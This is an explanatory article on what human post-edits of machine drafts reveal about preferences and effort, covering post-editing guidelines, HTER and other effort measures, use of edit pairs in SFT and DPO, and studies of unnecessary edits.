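# What human corrections to machine drafts reveal about preferences and effort

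## What is post-editing, and what can a correction mean?

Post-editing means correcting a machine-made draft, usually a translation, until it is fit for use. *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022) traces the name to the early years of machine translation, when a person edited a client's text after the system had translated it. Translation researchers have measured such corrections for decades. Developers of language models now collect the same kind of record, called an edit pair, which contains a machine draft and a person's edited version, and hope to learn from it what people prefer.

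Most post-editors are professional translators. Their software also suggests sentences from a translation memory, a database of earlier translations, so they may adapt a stored sentence, translate the next one unaided and post-edit a third. To post-edit, they read the original and the machine draft, look for errors, decide how to fix them and type the fixes. The International Organization for Standardization's post-editing standard, ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), lists the commercial reasons for post-editing as lower costs, faster product launches and translations of material that would otherwise stay untranslated. But repairing a poor draft can take longer than translating from scratch, as Koponen (2016) points out in *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort*.

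The practice has spread quickly. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* summarizes the European Language Industry Survey, which found that the share of professional translation businesses using machine translation rose from more than 30% in 2023 to more than 50% in 2025. GTS, a translation company, surveyed 212 freelance translators and found that about 48% post-edited frequently and another 40% occasionally.

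### Light and full post-editing

The industry distinguishes two levels of post-editing because clients do not always need the same quality. Light post-editors are told to make only the essential fixes quickly, above all to the meaning, while full post-editors are told to bring the text to publishable quality. ISO defines light post-editing as producing a "merely comprehensible text" and full post-editing as producing "a product comparable to a product obtained by human translation". Its requirements cover only full post-editing, though an annex describes light post-editing.

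More detailed rules come from TAUS, the Translation Automation User Society. Hu and Cadwell report that TAUS drew them up in 2010 with a research centre, the Centre for Next Generation Localization, as a baseline for companies to adapt. O'Brien sets the two lists side by side. In abridged form they read:

| Aspect of the text | Light post-editing | Full post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Correct | Correct |
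| Grammar and syntax | No explicit rule | Correct |
| Added or missing information | Fix | Fix |
| Offensive content | Edit | Edit |
| Key terminology | No explicit rule | Correct, following the client's list |
| Formatting | No explicit rule | Correct |
| Purely stylistic corrections | Not needed | No rule against them |
| The machine's own wording | Keep as much as possible | Keep as much as possible |

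As the last row shows, translators at both levels are told to keep the machine's wording where it is usable. This matters when edits are used as evidence of preferences, because a translator may leave a phrase unchanged to follow the instruction, not because they like it.

In practice, light and full post-editing are hard to separate because sources disagree about how each should treat grammar and style. Aranberri (2017), in *What Do Professional Translators Do when Post-Editing for the First Time?*, counts repairs to syntax as part of light post-editing, while Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra (2021), in *A short guide to post-editing*, tell translators to leave faulty grammar alone as long as the meaning is clear, and remind them that nobody will pay for the extra corrections. O'Brien reads the TAUS rules as including stylistic changes in full post-editing, yet translators who worked under the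 *Post-editing Instructions* (2009) had to do "full post-editing" while avoiding purely stylistic changes. Researchers can therefore infer little from a job's label about which changes the editor felt free to make.

ISO is revising the standard. The German standards body DIN (2026) published a draft in September with a new title, "Post-editing of non-human translation output", and an annex that covers generative AI and large language models alongside machine translation. Light post-editing keeps its own annex. In *ISO 18587*, an account from a trade association's standards committee written during the revision, Crossley reports that the customer's specifications will guide the choice of post-editing level.

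### One sentence, three editors

Suppose a machine translates a German safety instruction as "The device must be switched off after the cleaning," but the original says *vor der Reinigung*, "before the cleaning". The draft is in good English, but its advice is dangerous. Of three editors who receive it, the first changes one word, which gives "The device must be switched off before the cleaning." The second rewrites the sentence as "Switch off the device before cleaning it." The third leaves it alone. Such disagreement is ordinary. Koponen notes that post-editors differ over how much and what kind of editing a text needs.

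The change from "after" to "before" is error repair, a necessary edit without which the passage would be wrong in meaning or grammar. Both columns of the TAUS rules require it. But a reader can recognize the error only by checking the German source. ISO counts three texts in post-editing (the source, the machine output and the final version), and an edit pair stored without its source contains only the last two. Someone who sees only that pair can't tell this repair from a swap of one acceptable word for another.

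The second editor made the same repair but also turned "must be switched off" into a command. The second change is a preferential edit, a change to wording that was already accurate and grammatical. Aranberri takes the distinction from de Almeida and O'Brien, who in 2010 listed keeping preferential changes to a minimum among a post-editor's essential skills. The obvious explanation for such a change is personal taste. In an example from the *Post-editing Instructions*, an editor repairing a garbled machine-translated French sentence also replaced the correct adjective *exact* with *précis*. A comment beside the example says the replacement was unnecessary.

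The second editor could just as well have been following a house convention. Technical writers often use a controlled language, a form of ordinary language with a restricted vocabulary and short sentences. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra mention that such languages often avoid the passive voice. If the manufacturer's style guide prescribes direct commands, an editor who finds the passive more courteous will still write "Switch off the device". Such conventions are common in professional work, and do Carmo and Moorkens, in *Differentiating editing, post-editing, and revision*, list style guides, client terminology and consistency among the outside factors that change from project to project.

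The first editor, who kept the passive, may like it, or may have found the sentence good enough once it was safe. Stopping at an acceptable result instead of seeking the best one is what the American social scientist Herbert Simon called satisficing. In the 1950s, Simon argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best of all options, so they take the first one they find that meets a standard they have set.

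The pay and expected output in post-editing favor corrections that are good enough over the best possible ones. Do Carmo and Moorkens cite a 2018 estimate that the work pays, on average, 60–65% of the full rate per word, and they describe pressure on translators to be "efficient satisficers, not stalling optimisers". Aranberri quotes an expected output of about 5,000 words a day. Over eight hours, that leaves about 52 seconds to read and correct a nine-word sentence.

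Clients sometimes tell editors to make as few changes as possible. Under the *Post-editing Instructions*, an editor with two correct options should choose the one that takes fewer edits, and should leave the text unchanged if no improvement comes to mind straightaway. NIST, the US standards institute, also asked for the minimum number of edits when it evaluated translation systems for a government program called BOLT, because it used the count to measure the quality of the machine's output. The human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) is based on the same idea. An editor following such instructions would submit the version that takes fewer edits, even while thinking another version far better.

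The third editor's inaction is harder to defend. The guidelines at both levels require a correct meaning, so the "after" that this editor left in the draft is a missed error. The editor may have read only the English. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra describe a 2016 study by Nitzke in which twelve professionals and twelve students worked on six texts from English into German. Content errors were much more frequent when participants post-edited without the source text, while grammar and spelling errors were about equally common in all conditions. The drafts in that study came from an older, statistical system. Nitzke and Hansen-Schirra suspect that the more fluent output of neural systems makes content errors harder to notice, even for editors who have the source.

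### From corrections to training data

Developers of language models want to know which outputs people like better, and a common way to find out is to ask. A paid worker reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. The result is preference data: for each prompt $x$, a chosen text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). To turn choices into numbers, developers usually rely on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each text has a score $r$, and the probability of a choice depends on the gap between two scores:

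$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The formula describes someone choosing between two finished texts and has no term for the effort of producing either one.

Developers pay for each comparison they commission, while edits arise in ordinary use because people who need a usable text will correct a draft anyway. An edit is also more specific than a vote, since it marks the words the person changed and supplies replacements. Translation tools already use edits. O'Brien describes adaptive machine translation, in which the system learns from a translator's corrections in real time so that, in theory, the translator does not have to fix the same error again. To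 train a language model, a developer can label the edited text as chosen and the draft as rejected, assuming that people prefer the version they end up with.

The simplest form of training ignores the draft. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains a model to reproduce given texts, here the edited versions. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives to text $y$, and $y_{w,t}$ is the $t$-th word (strictly, word fragment) of the edited text, training reduces this loss:

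$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

Training makes the model more likely to produce each word of the edited text, given the words before it. If the third editor's sentence is in the training set, the model becomes more likely to write "after" in that context.

Preference optimization uses both texts and trains the model to favor the chosen one over the rejected one. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Developers had until then typically fitted a separate model of the score $r$ and then trained the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that this second step has an exact solution. At the optimum, the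 score of a text equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the developer can train on the pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_w - g_l\,]\big)$$

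Here $g_w$ is the log-probability that the model gives the chosen text minus the log-probability that the reference model gives it, and $g_l$ is the same difference for the rejected text. The loss falls when the chosen text gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected text does. In the first editor's pair, both texts begin with "The device must be switched off". Those six words contribute equally to both sides and cancel, so training mainly affects the choice between "before" and "after". The second editor's text differs from the draft from the first word, so training on it moves the model toward "before", the command and "cleaning it" all at once. The loss does not distinguish the correction that prevents an accident from the changes in style. The third editor's pair has no effect because the chosen and rejected texts are identical, so the gap is zero whatever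 the parameters are.

The record contains the change but not the reason for it, and what a developer should learn from the change depends on that reason. Correcting "after" is right for every reader of that manual. A preference for commands is one editor's own, and a house rule stops applying when the same editor works on another client's documents. If an editor stopped once the text was good enough, the edit shows only that the result was better than the draft, and the editor might have liked another version even more. From the second editor's sentence alone, a developer cannot tell whether the model should use the command form with everyone, with this editor, or only in this manufacturer's manuals.

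## How is the effort of editing measured?

An edit pair also doesn't show how much work the correction took. The editor who changed "after" to "before" in the safety instruction may have spotted the mistake at once, or may have gone back to the German three times. Researchers describe this work with three terms from Hans Krings's *Repairing Texts* (2001). Temporal effort is the time an edit takes, technical effort is the typing, deleting and moving, and cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find the error and plan the repair. Time is the easiest to observe and, for Krings, the most important economically, but it doesn't separate thinking from typing. Koponen reports that Krings considered cognitive effort decisive, because the amount of rewriting need not match the effort of finding an error and deciding how to correct it.

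Krings studied the thinking behind post-editing by asking editors to talk aloud as they worked. He counted how often their attention moved between the source, the machine's version, their own text and other resources, and took frequent moves as a sign of harder work. Machine sentences of medium quality took more effort to edit than poor ones. Krings attributed this to constant comparison between the source and the draft, since an editor can quickly discard a hopeless sentence but has to keep checking one that is nearly right. The method is limited because people can only report thoughts they are aware of, and talking slows them down and may change how they think.

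### Counting the edits with HTER

Researchers who have only the two texts can still estimate technical effort. A common way is HTER, which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, proposed for evaluating translation systems. It allows four operations: inserting a word, deleting a word, substituting one word for another, and shifting a run of neighboring words to another place. Each operation costs one edit, and a shift costs one however many words it moves and however far. If $I$, $D$, $S$ and $M$ are the numbers of insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts in the shortest route from the draft to the edited text, and $N$ is the number of words in the edited text, then

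$$\text{HTER} = \frac{I + D + S + M}{N}$$

The first editor's sentence, "The device must be switched off before the cleaning", has nine words and differs from the draft by one substitution, so its HTER is 1/9, or 0.11. (This count ignores capital letters and the full stop, which Snover and colleagues include.) The second editor's version, "Switch off the device before cleaning it", takes more steps:

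| Edit | Cost | Text after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shift "the device" behind "off" | 1 | must be switched off the device after the cleaning |
| Delete "must" and "be" | 2 | switched off the device after the cleaning |
| Substitute "switch" for "switched" | 1 | switch off the device after the cleaning |
| Substitute "before" for "after" | 1 | switch off the device before the cleaning |
| Delete "the" | 1 | switch off the device before cleaning |
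| Insert "it" | 1 | switch off the device before cleaning it |

Seven edits divided by seven words give an HTER of 1.00, even though four of the seven words come from the draft. The first two editors fixed the same error, but the second editor's score is nine times as high as the first's. The third editor left the dangerous "after" in place and gets a 0, the best possible score.

The fewest edits needed are easy to find by hand for a sentence like this one, but finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation once shifts are allowed. The program approximates it by repeatedly making the shift that most reduces the remaining edits. When no shift helps, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions still needed.

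Post-editing researchers usually divide the number of edits by the length of the edited text. Snover and colleagues instead divided by the average length of several reference translations, which people had written without seeing the draft, because they worried that "crafty annotators" could otherwise lower their scores by writing long sentences.

Snover and colleagues wanted to measure the distance from a machine draft to the nearest acceptable translation, because a larger distance would make the system look worse than it was. They gave 100 Arabic sentences, each translated by two systems, to four native English speakers, who edited using the machine's English and four reference translations. These annotators were coached to keep the edit rate low, and the software displayed the current number of edits as they worked. A good version took three to seven minutes per sentence. The drafts needed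 about 50 edits per 100 words to match the closest of the four references, but only about 34 to match the annotators' versions. In an earlier pilot, more experienced annotators had cut the rate by half instead of a third.

Snover and colleagues warned that without such coaching, annotators would save effort, for example by pasting in one of the references, and the scores would rise. But the coaching also made annotators too lenient. A second group of annotators, who checked the results without seeing the drafts, changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, mostly to fix small oversights such as errors in verb agreement.

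Ordinary post-editors don't see such a counter, and a client who wants a publishable text has no reason to train them to keep the count low. Koponen found that even editors told to change as little as possible made different numbers of changes to the same sentences. An HTER score from everyday work therefore reflects both the faults of the draft and the habits of the editor, and a single edited version isn't enough to separate the two.

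### Keystrokes, pauses, eye movements and ratings

HTER is calculated from the minimum number of edits needed, so it may differ from what the editor did. One editor can double-click "after" and type six letters over it. Another can delete the whole sentence and retype it, which takes more than fifty keystrokes. Both produce the same text and get a score of 0.11. Koponen saw both habits in keystroke logs, which record each key an editor presses and when. Some editors reused every word they could, while others deleted words and typed the same ones again.

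Researchers now often collect such logs together with the texts. In *DivEMT*, Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues (2022) logged the keystrokes, editing times and pauses of 18 professional translators working from English into six languages. Collectors of preference data could keep the same kind of record. PET, the editing program used for *DivEMT*, does not record mouse use. Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019) also used PET in *Estimating post-editing effort*, and they suspect that mouse use explains why keystroke counts had hardly any advantage over HTER for one of their five translators.

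Editors spend most of their time reading and doing other things that involve no typing, so researchers also study the pauses between keystrokes. In 2005, O'Brien found that long pauses were associated with features of the source text that she had identified as potentially difficult, but in a second study a year later she had trouble connecting the place and length of a pause with what the editor was thinking. Lacruz and Shreve instead count short pauses, hypothesizing that demanding sentences produce more of them per word. DivEMT includes counts of pauses longer than 0.3 seconds and longer than one second. Pauses of any length are ambiguous, because the editor may be planning a correction, looking up a term, rereading the last correction or reading on.

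An eye tracker removes some of this ambiguity. It bounces infrared light off the eye to detect where on the screen a person is looking, and researchers count and time the fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on a word. They usually interpret long or repeated fixations as a sign of harder thinking. In a 2011 experiment by Carl and colleagues, post-editors looked mainly at the text they were correcting, whereas people translating from scratch looked at the source more often and for longer. Eye tracking can help show whether an editor checked *vor der Reinigung* at all, but not whether the editor's gaze stayed on "after" because of doubt about the word or a search for a better one.

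The cheapest method is to ask people how much editing effort a sentence needs. A 2012 evaluation used a five-point scale, from 1 for a sentence that had to be translated from scratch to 5 for one that needed little or no editing. Raters often give such scores as predictions, and Moorkens, O'Brien and colleagues (2015) note in *Correlations of perceived post-editing effort with measurements of actual effort* that developers have trained models on them to estimate how far a translation can be trusted. However, raters disagree with one another, and sentence length can affect their scores. Koponen examined 144 sentences from the 2012 evaluation, concentrating on those where the rating and the HTER score conflicted, and found that long sentences tended to get poor ratings even when the editors had changed few words.

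### Long thought for a small edit

Some small edits take a long time because the editor has trouble wording the correction, not finding the error. Zaretskaya, Vela and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Measuring Post-editing Time and Effort for Different Types of Machine Translation Errors* by showing editors where the error was. They chose machine translations of English sentences into German that each had a single error, put the error in braces, and asked 19 translation students to correct only the text inside. The students spent an average of 58.9 seconds on a sentence with a style error, although they changed only about 9% of it. They spent 29.3 seconds on a sentence with a wrong date or time, although its edit score was 1.0, equivalent to changing every word.

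Each of those averages covers one sentence edited by a handful of students, so they illustrate the point but don't prove much about style or dates. The evidence from all 861 edits is stronger. Zaretskaya and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between editing time and the amount of editing, on a scale where 1 means the two rise together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The students also disagreed about the wording, even with the error marked for them. For 13% of the sentences every student wrote a different version, and for 17% they all wrote the same one.

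The kind of error affects how long editing takes. Koponen and her colleagues compared sentences that had similar numbers of changes but took editors either a long or a short time per word. The slow sentences had more mistranslated idioms, words in the wrong order and words that had to be replaced with a different part of speech, such as a noun with a verb. In the fast ones, editors more often corrected the form of a word, swapped in a synonym or removed an unnecessary article. In HTER, a wrong verb ending and a mistranslated noun count equally.

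### How well do the measures agree?

Scarton and colleagues made one of the most direct comparisons of editing time with other measures. Five professional translators post-edited the same 1,047 segments, mostly single sentences. The segments had been translated from English into Spanish by 41 systems for competitions held between 2008 and 2012. The researchers ranked the segments by editing time per word and checked how closely other measures reproduced that order. These included adequacy ratings, in which crowd workers judged how well a translation expressed the meaning of a reference translation, and BLEU, an automatic score based on the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference.

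| Measure | Rank correlation with editing time per word, all five editors | One editor's measure against the other four editors' time |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.76 | 0.54–0.60 |
| HTER | 0.69 | 0.45–0.62 |
| Adequacy rating by crowd workers | 0.52 | 0.51–0.61 |
| BLEU | 0.33 | not reported |
| Editing time per word | 1.00 (by definition) | 0.58–0.63 |

The middle column supports using HTER as a rough stand-in for time. Measures based on the actual editing did better than quality ratings, and much better than a comparison with an independent translation. But the bottom row of the last column shows a limit on all of these measures, because even an exact record of one editor's time agreed only moderately with the time the other four needed. Editing time depends partly on the editor, so it is risky to treat one editor's slow edit as proof that a sentence is difficult.

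The correlation of 0.69 is much higher than the 0.10 that Zaretskaya and colleagues found, but their study design probably explains much of the difference. Each sentence had one marked error, so the amount of necessary editing could not vary much, and they combined raw times from students who worked at different speeds. In the Spanish data, the drafts came from systems of very different quality, so some segments needed almost no editing while others needed extensive rewriting. HTER distinguishes good drafts from terrible ones fairly well, but it is a much poorer guide to editing time when each draft has only a small fault, which is closer to what editors get from current systems. Zouhar and colleagues found in 2021 that better systems reduce edits more clearly than they reduce time.

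Measures of thinking agree somewhat better with one another. In a doctoral thesis, Nunes Vieira (2016) collected eye movements, ratings and think-aloud reports in one post-editing study and found that the think-aloud reports correlated with both other measures. This gives some support to Krings's method. However, *Assessing MT with measures of PE effort* describes the three kinds of effort as closely related but finds only weak correlations among them in earlier research.

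### Is a heavily edited draft a bad draft?

HTER began as a measure of quality, and Snover and colleagues had good evidence for that use. On their Arabic sentences, it correlated at 0.63 with the average of two judges' scores for fluency and accuracy, while the two judges' scores correlated with each other at only 0.48.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, doubted that this result would hold more widely. The original test covered one language pair and two systems, one strong and one weak, a contrast that tends to inflate a correlation. The coaching had also taught annotators to minimize HTER specifically, which biased comparisons with rival measures. Graham and colleagues repeated the test with translations from 131 systems in nine language pairs. They told volunteer editors to make as few changes as possible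 but did not coach them, and they collected at least 15 ratings of each translation from crowd workers. The correlation between HTER and rated adequacy ranged from 0.54 for English into German to 0.78 for German into English.

In a 2013 competition, research teams built systems to predict the quality of English–Spanish translations, and the organizers scored the predictions against HTER. When Graham and colleagues scored the same predictions against human ratings, the systems' ranking changed considerably, and the system that had correlated fifth best with HTER came first. HTER and the ratings correlated at 0.68 on these data, evidently too weakly to be interchangeable.

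Some translations in that competition had a perfect HTER of 0 but poor ratings. In one case, the post-editor had left an ungrammatical Spanish draft unchanged. In another, the rating was too low. The machine had translated "a straightforward man" as *un hombre sencillo* ("a simple man"). The raters compared it with a reference that read *un hombre sincero* ("a sincere man") and marked it down, although either translation was acceptable.

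The number of edits is also a poor guide to how much harm an error could do. Scarton and colleagues give the example of a product review that warns "Do not buy this product" and becomes "Do buy this product" in the machine draft. An editor needs to insert only one word, but the uncorrected draft gives readers the opposite advice. Their other example, "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last", needs at least five edits but doesn't mislead readers.

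The dispute is partly about purpose. Graham and colleagues recommend human ratings because they want to know how good a translation is. Scarton and colleagues want to know how long it will take to correct, and HTER did better than the ratings for that purpose. They also cite a 2018 study by Bentivogli and colleagues, which found that edit rates calculated against several references tracked adequacy ratings better than ordinary HTER did. This would make sense if a single edited version reflects too much of one editor's taste, because the calculation with several references uses whichever is closest to the draft.

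### Predicting correction time for grammar tools

Nearly all of this research concerns translation, but in October 2025 Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues published *Time Is Effort*, with the first large set of correction times for grammar tools, which suggest a corrected version of a person's English. They took 5,789 sentences from two standard tests and prepared three versions of each: the original and the outputs of two tools from 2019 and 2020. Eight professional editors at Scribendi, an editing company, corrected the resulting 17,367 sentences. Each version of a sentence went to a different editor, so nobody got faster by seeing the same sentence again. As in the HTER experiments, the editors were told to make minimal edits and avoid rewriting.

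An online survey timed each correction. The editors could take breaks, and Vadehra and colleagues discarded times above 250 seconds, but shorter interruptions would remain in the data. The editors took an average of 31.2 seconds to correct an original sentence and 26.8 or 27.5 seconds to correct one that a tool had already processed, depending on the tool. The tools saved about four seconds per sentence, or 12 to 14% of the time. The editors still spent close to half a minute on each sentence because they had to read it, compare it with the original and decide whether anything was wrong.

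Vadehra and colleagues then tried to predict the editing time from the texts alone. A program sorted the edits into 24 types, such as spelling, punctuation and verb tense. A simple linear model then estimated the time from the number of edits of each type, the number of edited words and the lengths of the two texts. Its predictions were off by almost 19 seconds on average and had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times, so these inputs account for about a third of the variation in time. Large neural models did no better, which suggests that much of the rest depends on things the texts don't contain, such as the editor's speed and hesitation.

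In the linear model, a catch-all category for paraphrasing and rewriting had the strongest influence on editing time, followed by punctuation. Spelling had much less influence. Sentences that needed no correction took about three seconds less than the model would otherwise predict. The influence of each edit type depends on how much the number of such edits varies between sentences as well as on how hard they are, so it does not show how long a single edit takes.

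The researchers also used the model to rank 33 grammar tools by the predicted time needed to correct their output, and compared this ranking with those of human judges. The rankings largely agreed on two collections of texts, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.63 between shorter predicted times and better human scores. On a third collection, which included newer tools, the judges instead preferred output with longer predicted correction times. The top-ranked texts there came from GPT-3.5 and human editors, who had made two to three times as many changes as the other tools. Nobody had post-edited the output for this comparison, so Vadehra and colleagues measured its distance from existing reference corrections. Good but freely rewritten sentences were far from those references, so the model predicted longer correction times for them.

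## Do editors change only what is wrong?

Fixing a wrong word and replacing a good one can produce the same HTER score, so researchers have to check whether the draft needed each edit. They have repeatedly found that many edits were unnecessary, even when editors were told to leave correct text alone.

De Almeida (2013), in *Translating the post-editor*, defines essential and preferential changes in terms that later researchers have borrowed. A change is essential if, without it, the sentence would break a rule found in accepted grammar books or would not match the information in the source. A change is preferential if the draft was already grammatical, intelligible and accurate. Because the test depends on the draft rather than the quality of the change, an editor who turns a correct but wooden sentence into an elegant one has made a preferential change.

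### How many edits are preferential?

De Almeida applied the test to eight translators working into French and ten working into Brazilian Portuguese. They all corrected a statistical system's translations of the same 74 segments, about 1,000 words of English documentation for Autodesk's design software. She recorded the changes they made, the errors they introduced and the essential changes they failed to make.

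| Share of all recorded items | French | Brazilian Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Essential changes made | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Preferential changes | 24.6% | 15.6% |
| Essential changes not made, and new errors | 15.3% | 20.4% |

Across both languages, new errors made up 4.9% of the items. All these percentages include omissions, which are changes editors should have made but didn't, so they understate the share of preferential edits among the changes editors made. Without omissions, 813 of the 3,670 changes (about 22%) were preferential, and roughly one in 18 introduced an error. In *Preferential changes in revision and post-editing*, Nitzke and Gros (2020) calculate from the same data that the average editor made an unnecessary change every 22 words.

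The translators weren't supposed to do this, because De Almeida had given them much the same rules as the *Post-editing Instructions*, including the ban on purely stylistic changes.

She classified the edits alone, so her figures depend on her own judgment. She checked the whole set three times, at least a month apart, and two experienced language professionals then agreed with her classifications in a sample of about 5% of the segments. She expected that a full second classification would have produced some disagreements, and mentions a 2012 study in which reviewers disagreed on about 27% of the segments. A difference of a few percentage points between studies of this kind therefore doesn't mean much.

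Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, tried to reduce this problem by classifying edits jointly and discussing the doubtful ones. They studied five translation students who corrected a Finnish translation of a BBC page explaining how readers can send in material. A rule-based, a statistical and a neural system had each translated nine of the page's 27 segments. The students' light post-editing brief allowed them to change the sentence structure only if the meaning was wrong or unclear. They edited 679 words and punctuation marks. Koponen and Salmi assessed whether the draft had needed each edit and whether the result was correct.

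| Result of the edit | Necessary | Unnecessary | Partly necessary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 377 | 235 | 8 | 620 |
| Wrong | 20 | 36 | 3 | 59 |
| Total | 397 | 271 | 11 | 679 |

The paper gives two figures for unnecessary edits, 34% in the abstract and 38% in the conclusion. Both refer to the same 235 correct but unnecessary edits. The lower figure is their share of all 679 edits, and the higher one is their share of the 620 correct edits. Neither includes the 36 edits in which a student replaced something correct with something wrong. With those added, 271 of the 679 edits, or 40%, changed text that was already fine. This figure is more useful for judging how often an edit points to a fault in the draft.

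The table also shows that about 13% of unnecessary edits left an error, compared with 5% of necessary ones. A developer who assumes that the edited version is always at least as good as the draft will be wrong most often where the draft needed no correction.

The 40% is not directly comparable with de Almeida's 22%. Koponen and Salmi counted edited words, whereas de Almeida counted changes, each of which could cover several words. An editor who rewrites a correct five-word phrase adds one preferential edit to de Almeida's count but might add five to Koponen and Salmi's. Their study also had only five editors, all of them students.

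### Which edits were mostly taste?

Koponen and Salmi found that most insertions (84%), changes to a word's form (70%) and word replacements (67%) were necessary, but most changes to word order (80%) and deletions (70%) were unnecessary.

Features of the Finnish language explain these edits. Finnish marks the role of a noun with an ending, so a writer can usually move words around without changing who does what to whom, and most of the students' reordering was stylistic. Most of the deleted words were subject pronouns such as "we" and "you", which Finnish allows but does not require. Deleting them makes an already correct sentence sound less like a translation from English. However, 10% of the deletions removed information that the text needed.

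These percentages would not carry over to a language like English, in which "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" mean different things. An English editor who changes the word order is more likely to be fixing an error. The method might carry over, though. Researchers who know which kinds of edit are usually optional in a language can treat those edits as weaker evidence of an error, even when they can't check every sentence against its source.

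Some of the edits that Koponen and Salmi counted as unnecessary were not really matters of taste. Finnish has a singular "you" and a plural one that is also the polite form, and the machine draft mixed the two. Edits that made them consistent counted as unnecessary because the brief for light post-editing did not require consistency between sentences. Koponen and Salmi say consistency would matter more in full post-editing. A new verb in Finnish may also require a different ending on the noun that goes with it. The researchers marked the new ending as unnecessary if the student could have avoided it by choosing another verb, even though the chosen verb required it.

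Whether an edit is preferential therefore depends on the editor's instructions. The same change could be a waste of time in one job and required in another, so an edit pair stored without its instructions doesn't show which it was.

### Why do editors change correct text?

Nitzke and Gros call the habit over-editing, which they define as changing more than the guidelines require. Researchers had seen it before post-editing became common, in translators who adapted sentences from a translation memory. Nitzke and Gros describe a 2016 experiment by Mellinger and Shreve in which nine participants translated a text with suggestions from such a memory. Some suggestions were exact matches, which are stored translations of the identical source sentence. Others were fuzzy matches, which are translations of a similar sentence and always needed some adjustment.

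Mellinger and Shreve told participants not to change segments that did not need it. Participants still changed 60% of the exact matches that were already correct, and only 74% of the fuzzy matches, all of which needed changes. Their decision to edit therefore depended only weakly on whether an edit was necessary.

Mellinger and Shreve suggest two reasons why translators change wording that isn't wrong. A person who is given a finished translation has nothing to create, and so looks for mistakes. Translators also form their own version of a sentence as they read the source, then compare the suggested translation with it and tend to change the suggestion to match. Nitzke and Gros think the same happens in post-editing, where the machine's wording may be sound but differ from what the translator had in mind. They add that some translators feel an urge to perfect every part of a text, regardless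 of the guidelines.

If this explanation is right, a preferential edit contains some information about taste, but not much. It shows which wording came to the editor first, but not that the editor would have picked that wording from a list or objected to the machine's wording in a colleague's text.

### What happens when the draft is a human translation?

Researchers can also measure editors' contribution by giving them a professional's translation to edit. If editors change only errors, they should leave most of it alone.

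Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, tried this in the language department of a multinational insurance company. Outside translators who regularly worked for the company translated German documents into English, French and Italian, as did neural systems trained partly on the company's own texts. Ten of the company's in-house translators then received texts in which half of the segments came from a person and half from a machine. Fischer and Läubli told them that the whole text was machine output, partly because many translators are suspicious of machine translation and might otherwise have judged it more harshly than the human work. The in-house translators had 90 minutes to correct spelling and grammar, but not style.

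| Translation from German into | Edits per 100 words: human text | Edits per 100 words: machine text | Segments edited: human text | Segments edited: machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.22 | 4.71 | 13% | 25% |
| French | 7.42 | 7.99 | 28% | 38% |
| Italian | 3.67 | 3.81 | 27% | 20% |

English was the only language in which the machine text needed clearly more editing per 100 words than the human text. In Italian, the translators edited a larger share of the human segments than of the machine segments, though the difference could be due to chance. One translator complained that the neural system had "overcorrected" a sentence that a person had actually written.

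Human translations contain errors too, so some of these edits must have been repairs rather than editing for its own sake. Fischer and Läubli had asked the translators to flag wrong terms, omissions and typographical faults in the original segments. The proportions of flagged segments were similar for human and machine text, with no statistically significant difference in any language. In French, for example, the translators flagged a wrong term in 11% of the human segments and 16% of the machine segments.

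The flags also show roughly how much of the editing these errors could explain. Across the three languages, the translators edited 152 human segments but flagged at most 88 for any of the three kinds of error, so they edited at least 64 without flagging one. Not all of these 64 edits were preferential, since the translators could also correct grammar, spelling and mistranslations, which had no flag. Unlike in de Almeida's study, nobody judged the edits one by one, so the share that was preferential lies somewhere between none and most.

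Mixing machine and human translations may also have created some work for the editor. The German word *Einzelfirma* (a sole proprietorship) was *entreprise individuelle* in the machine's French and *raison individuelle* in the human translator's, and the editor asked for a single term. The company's terminology list specified the machine's term. For terms not on the list, the editor would probably have objected to whichever version came second, even if both were acceptable.

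Fischer and Läubli had no comparison group that knew which segments were human, so their results don't show that the label "machine translation" caused any of the edits. But they found that even professional work can receive a few edits per 100 words. If a language model's draft comes back with that many changes, the developer can't conclude that a professional would have written something better.

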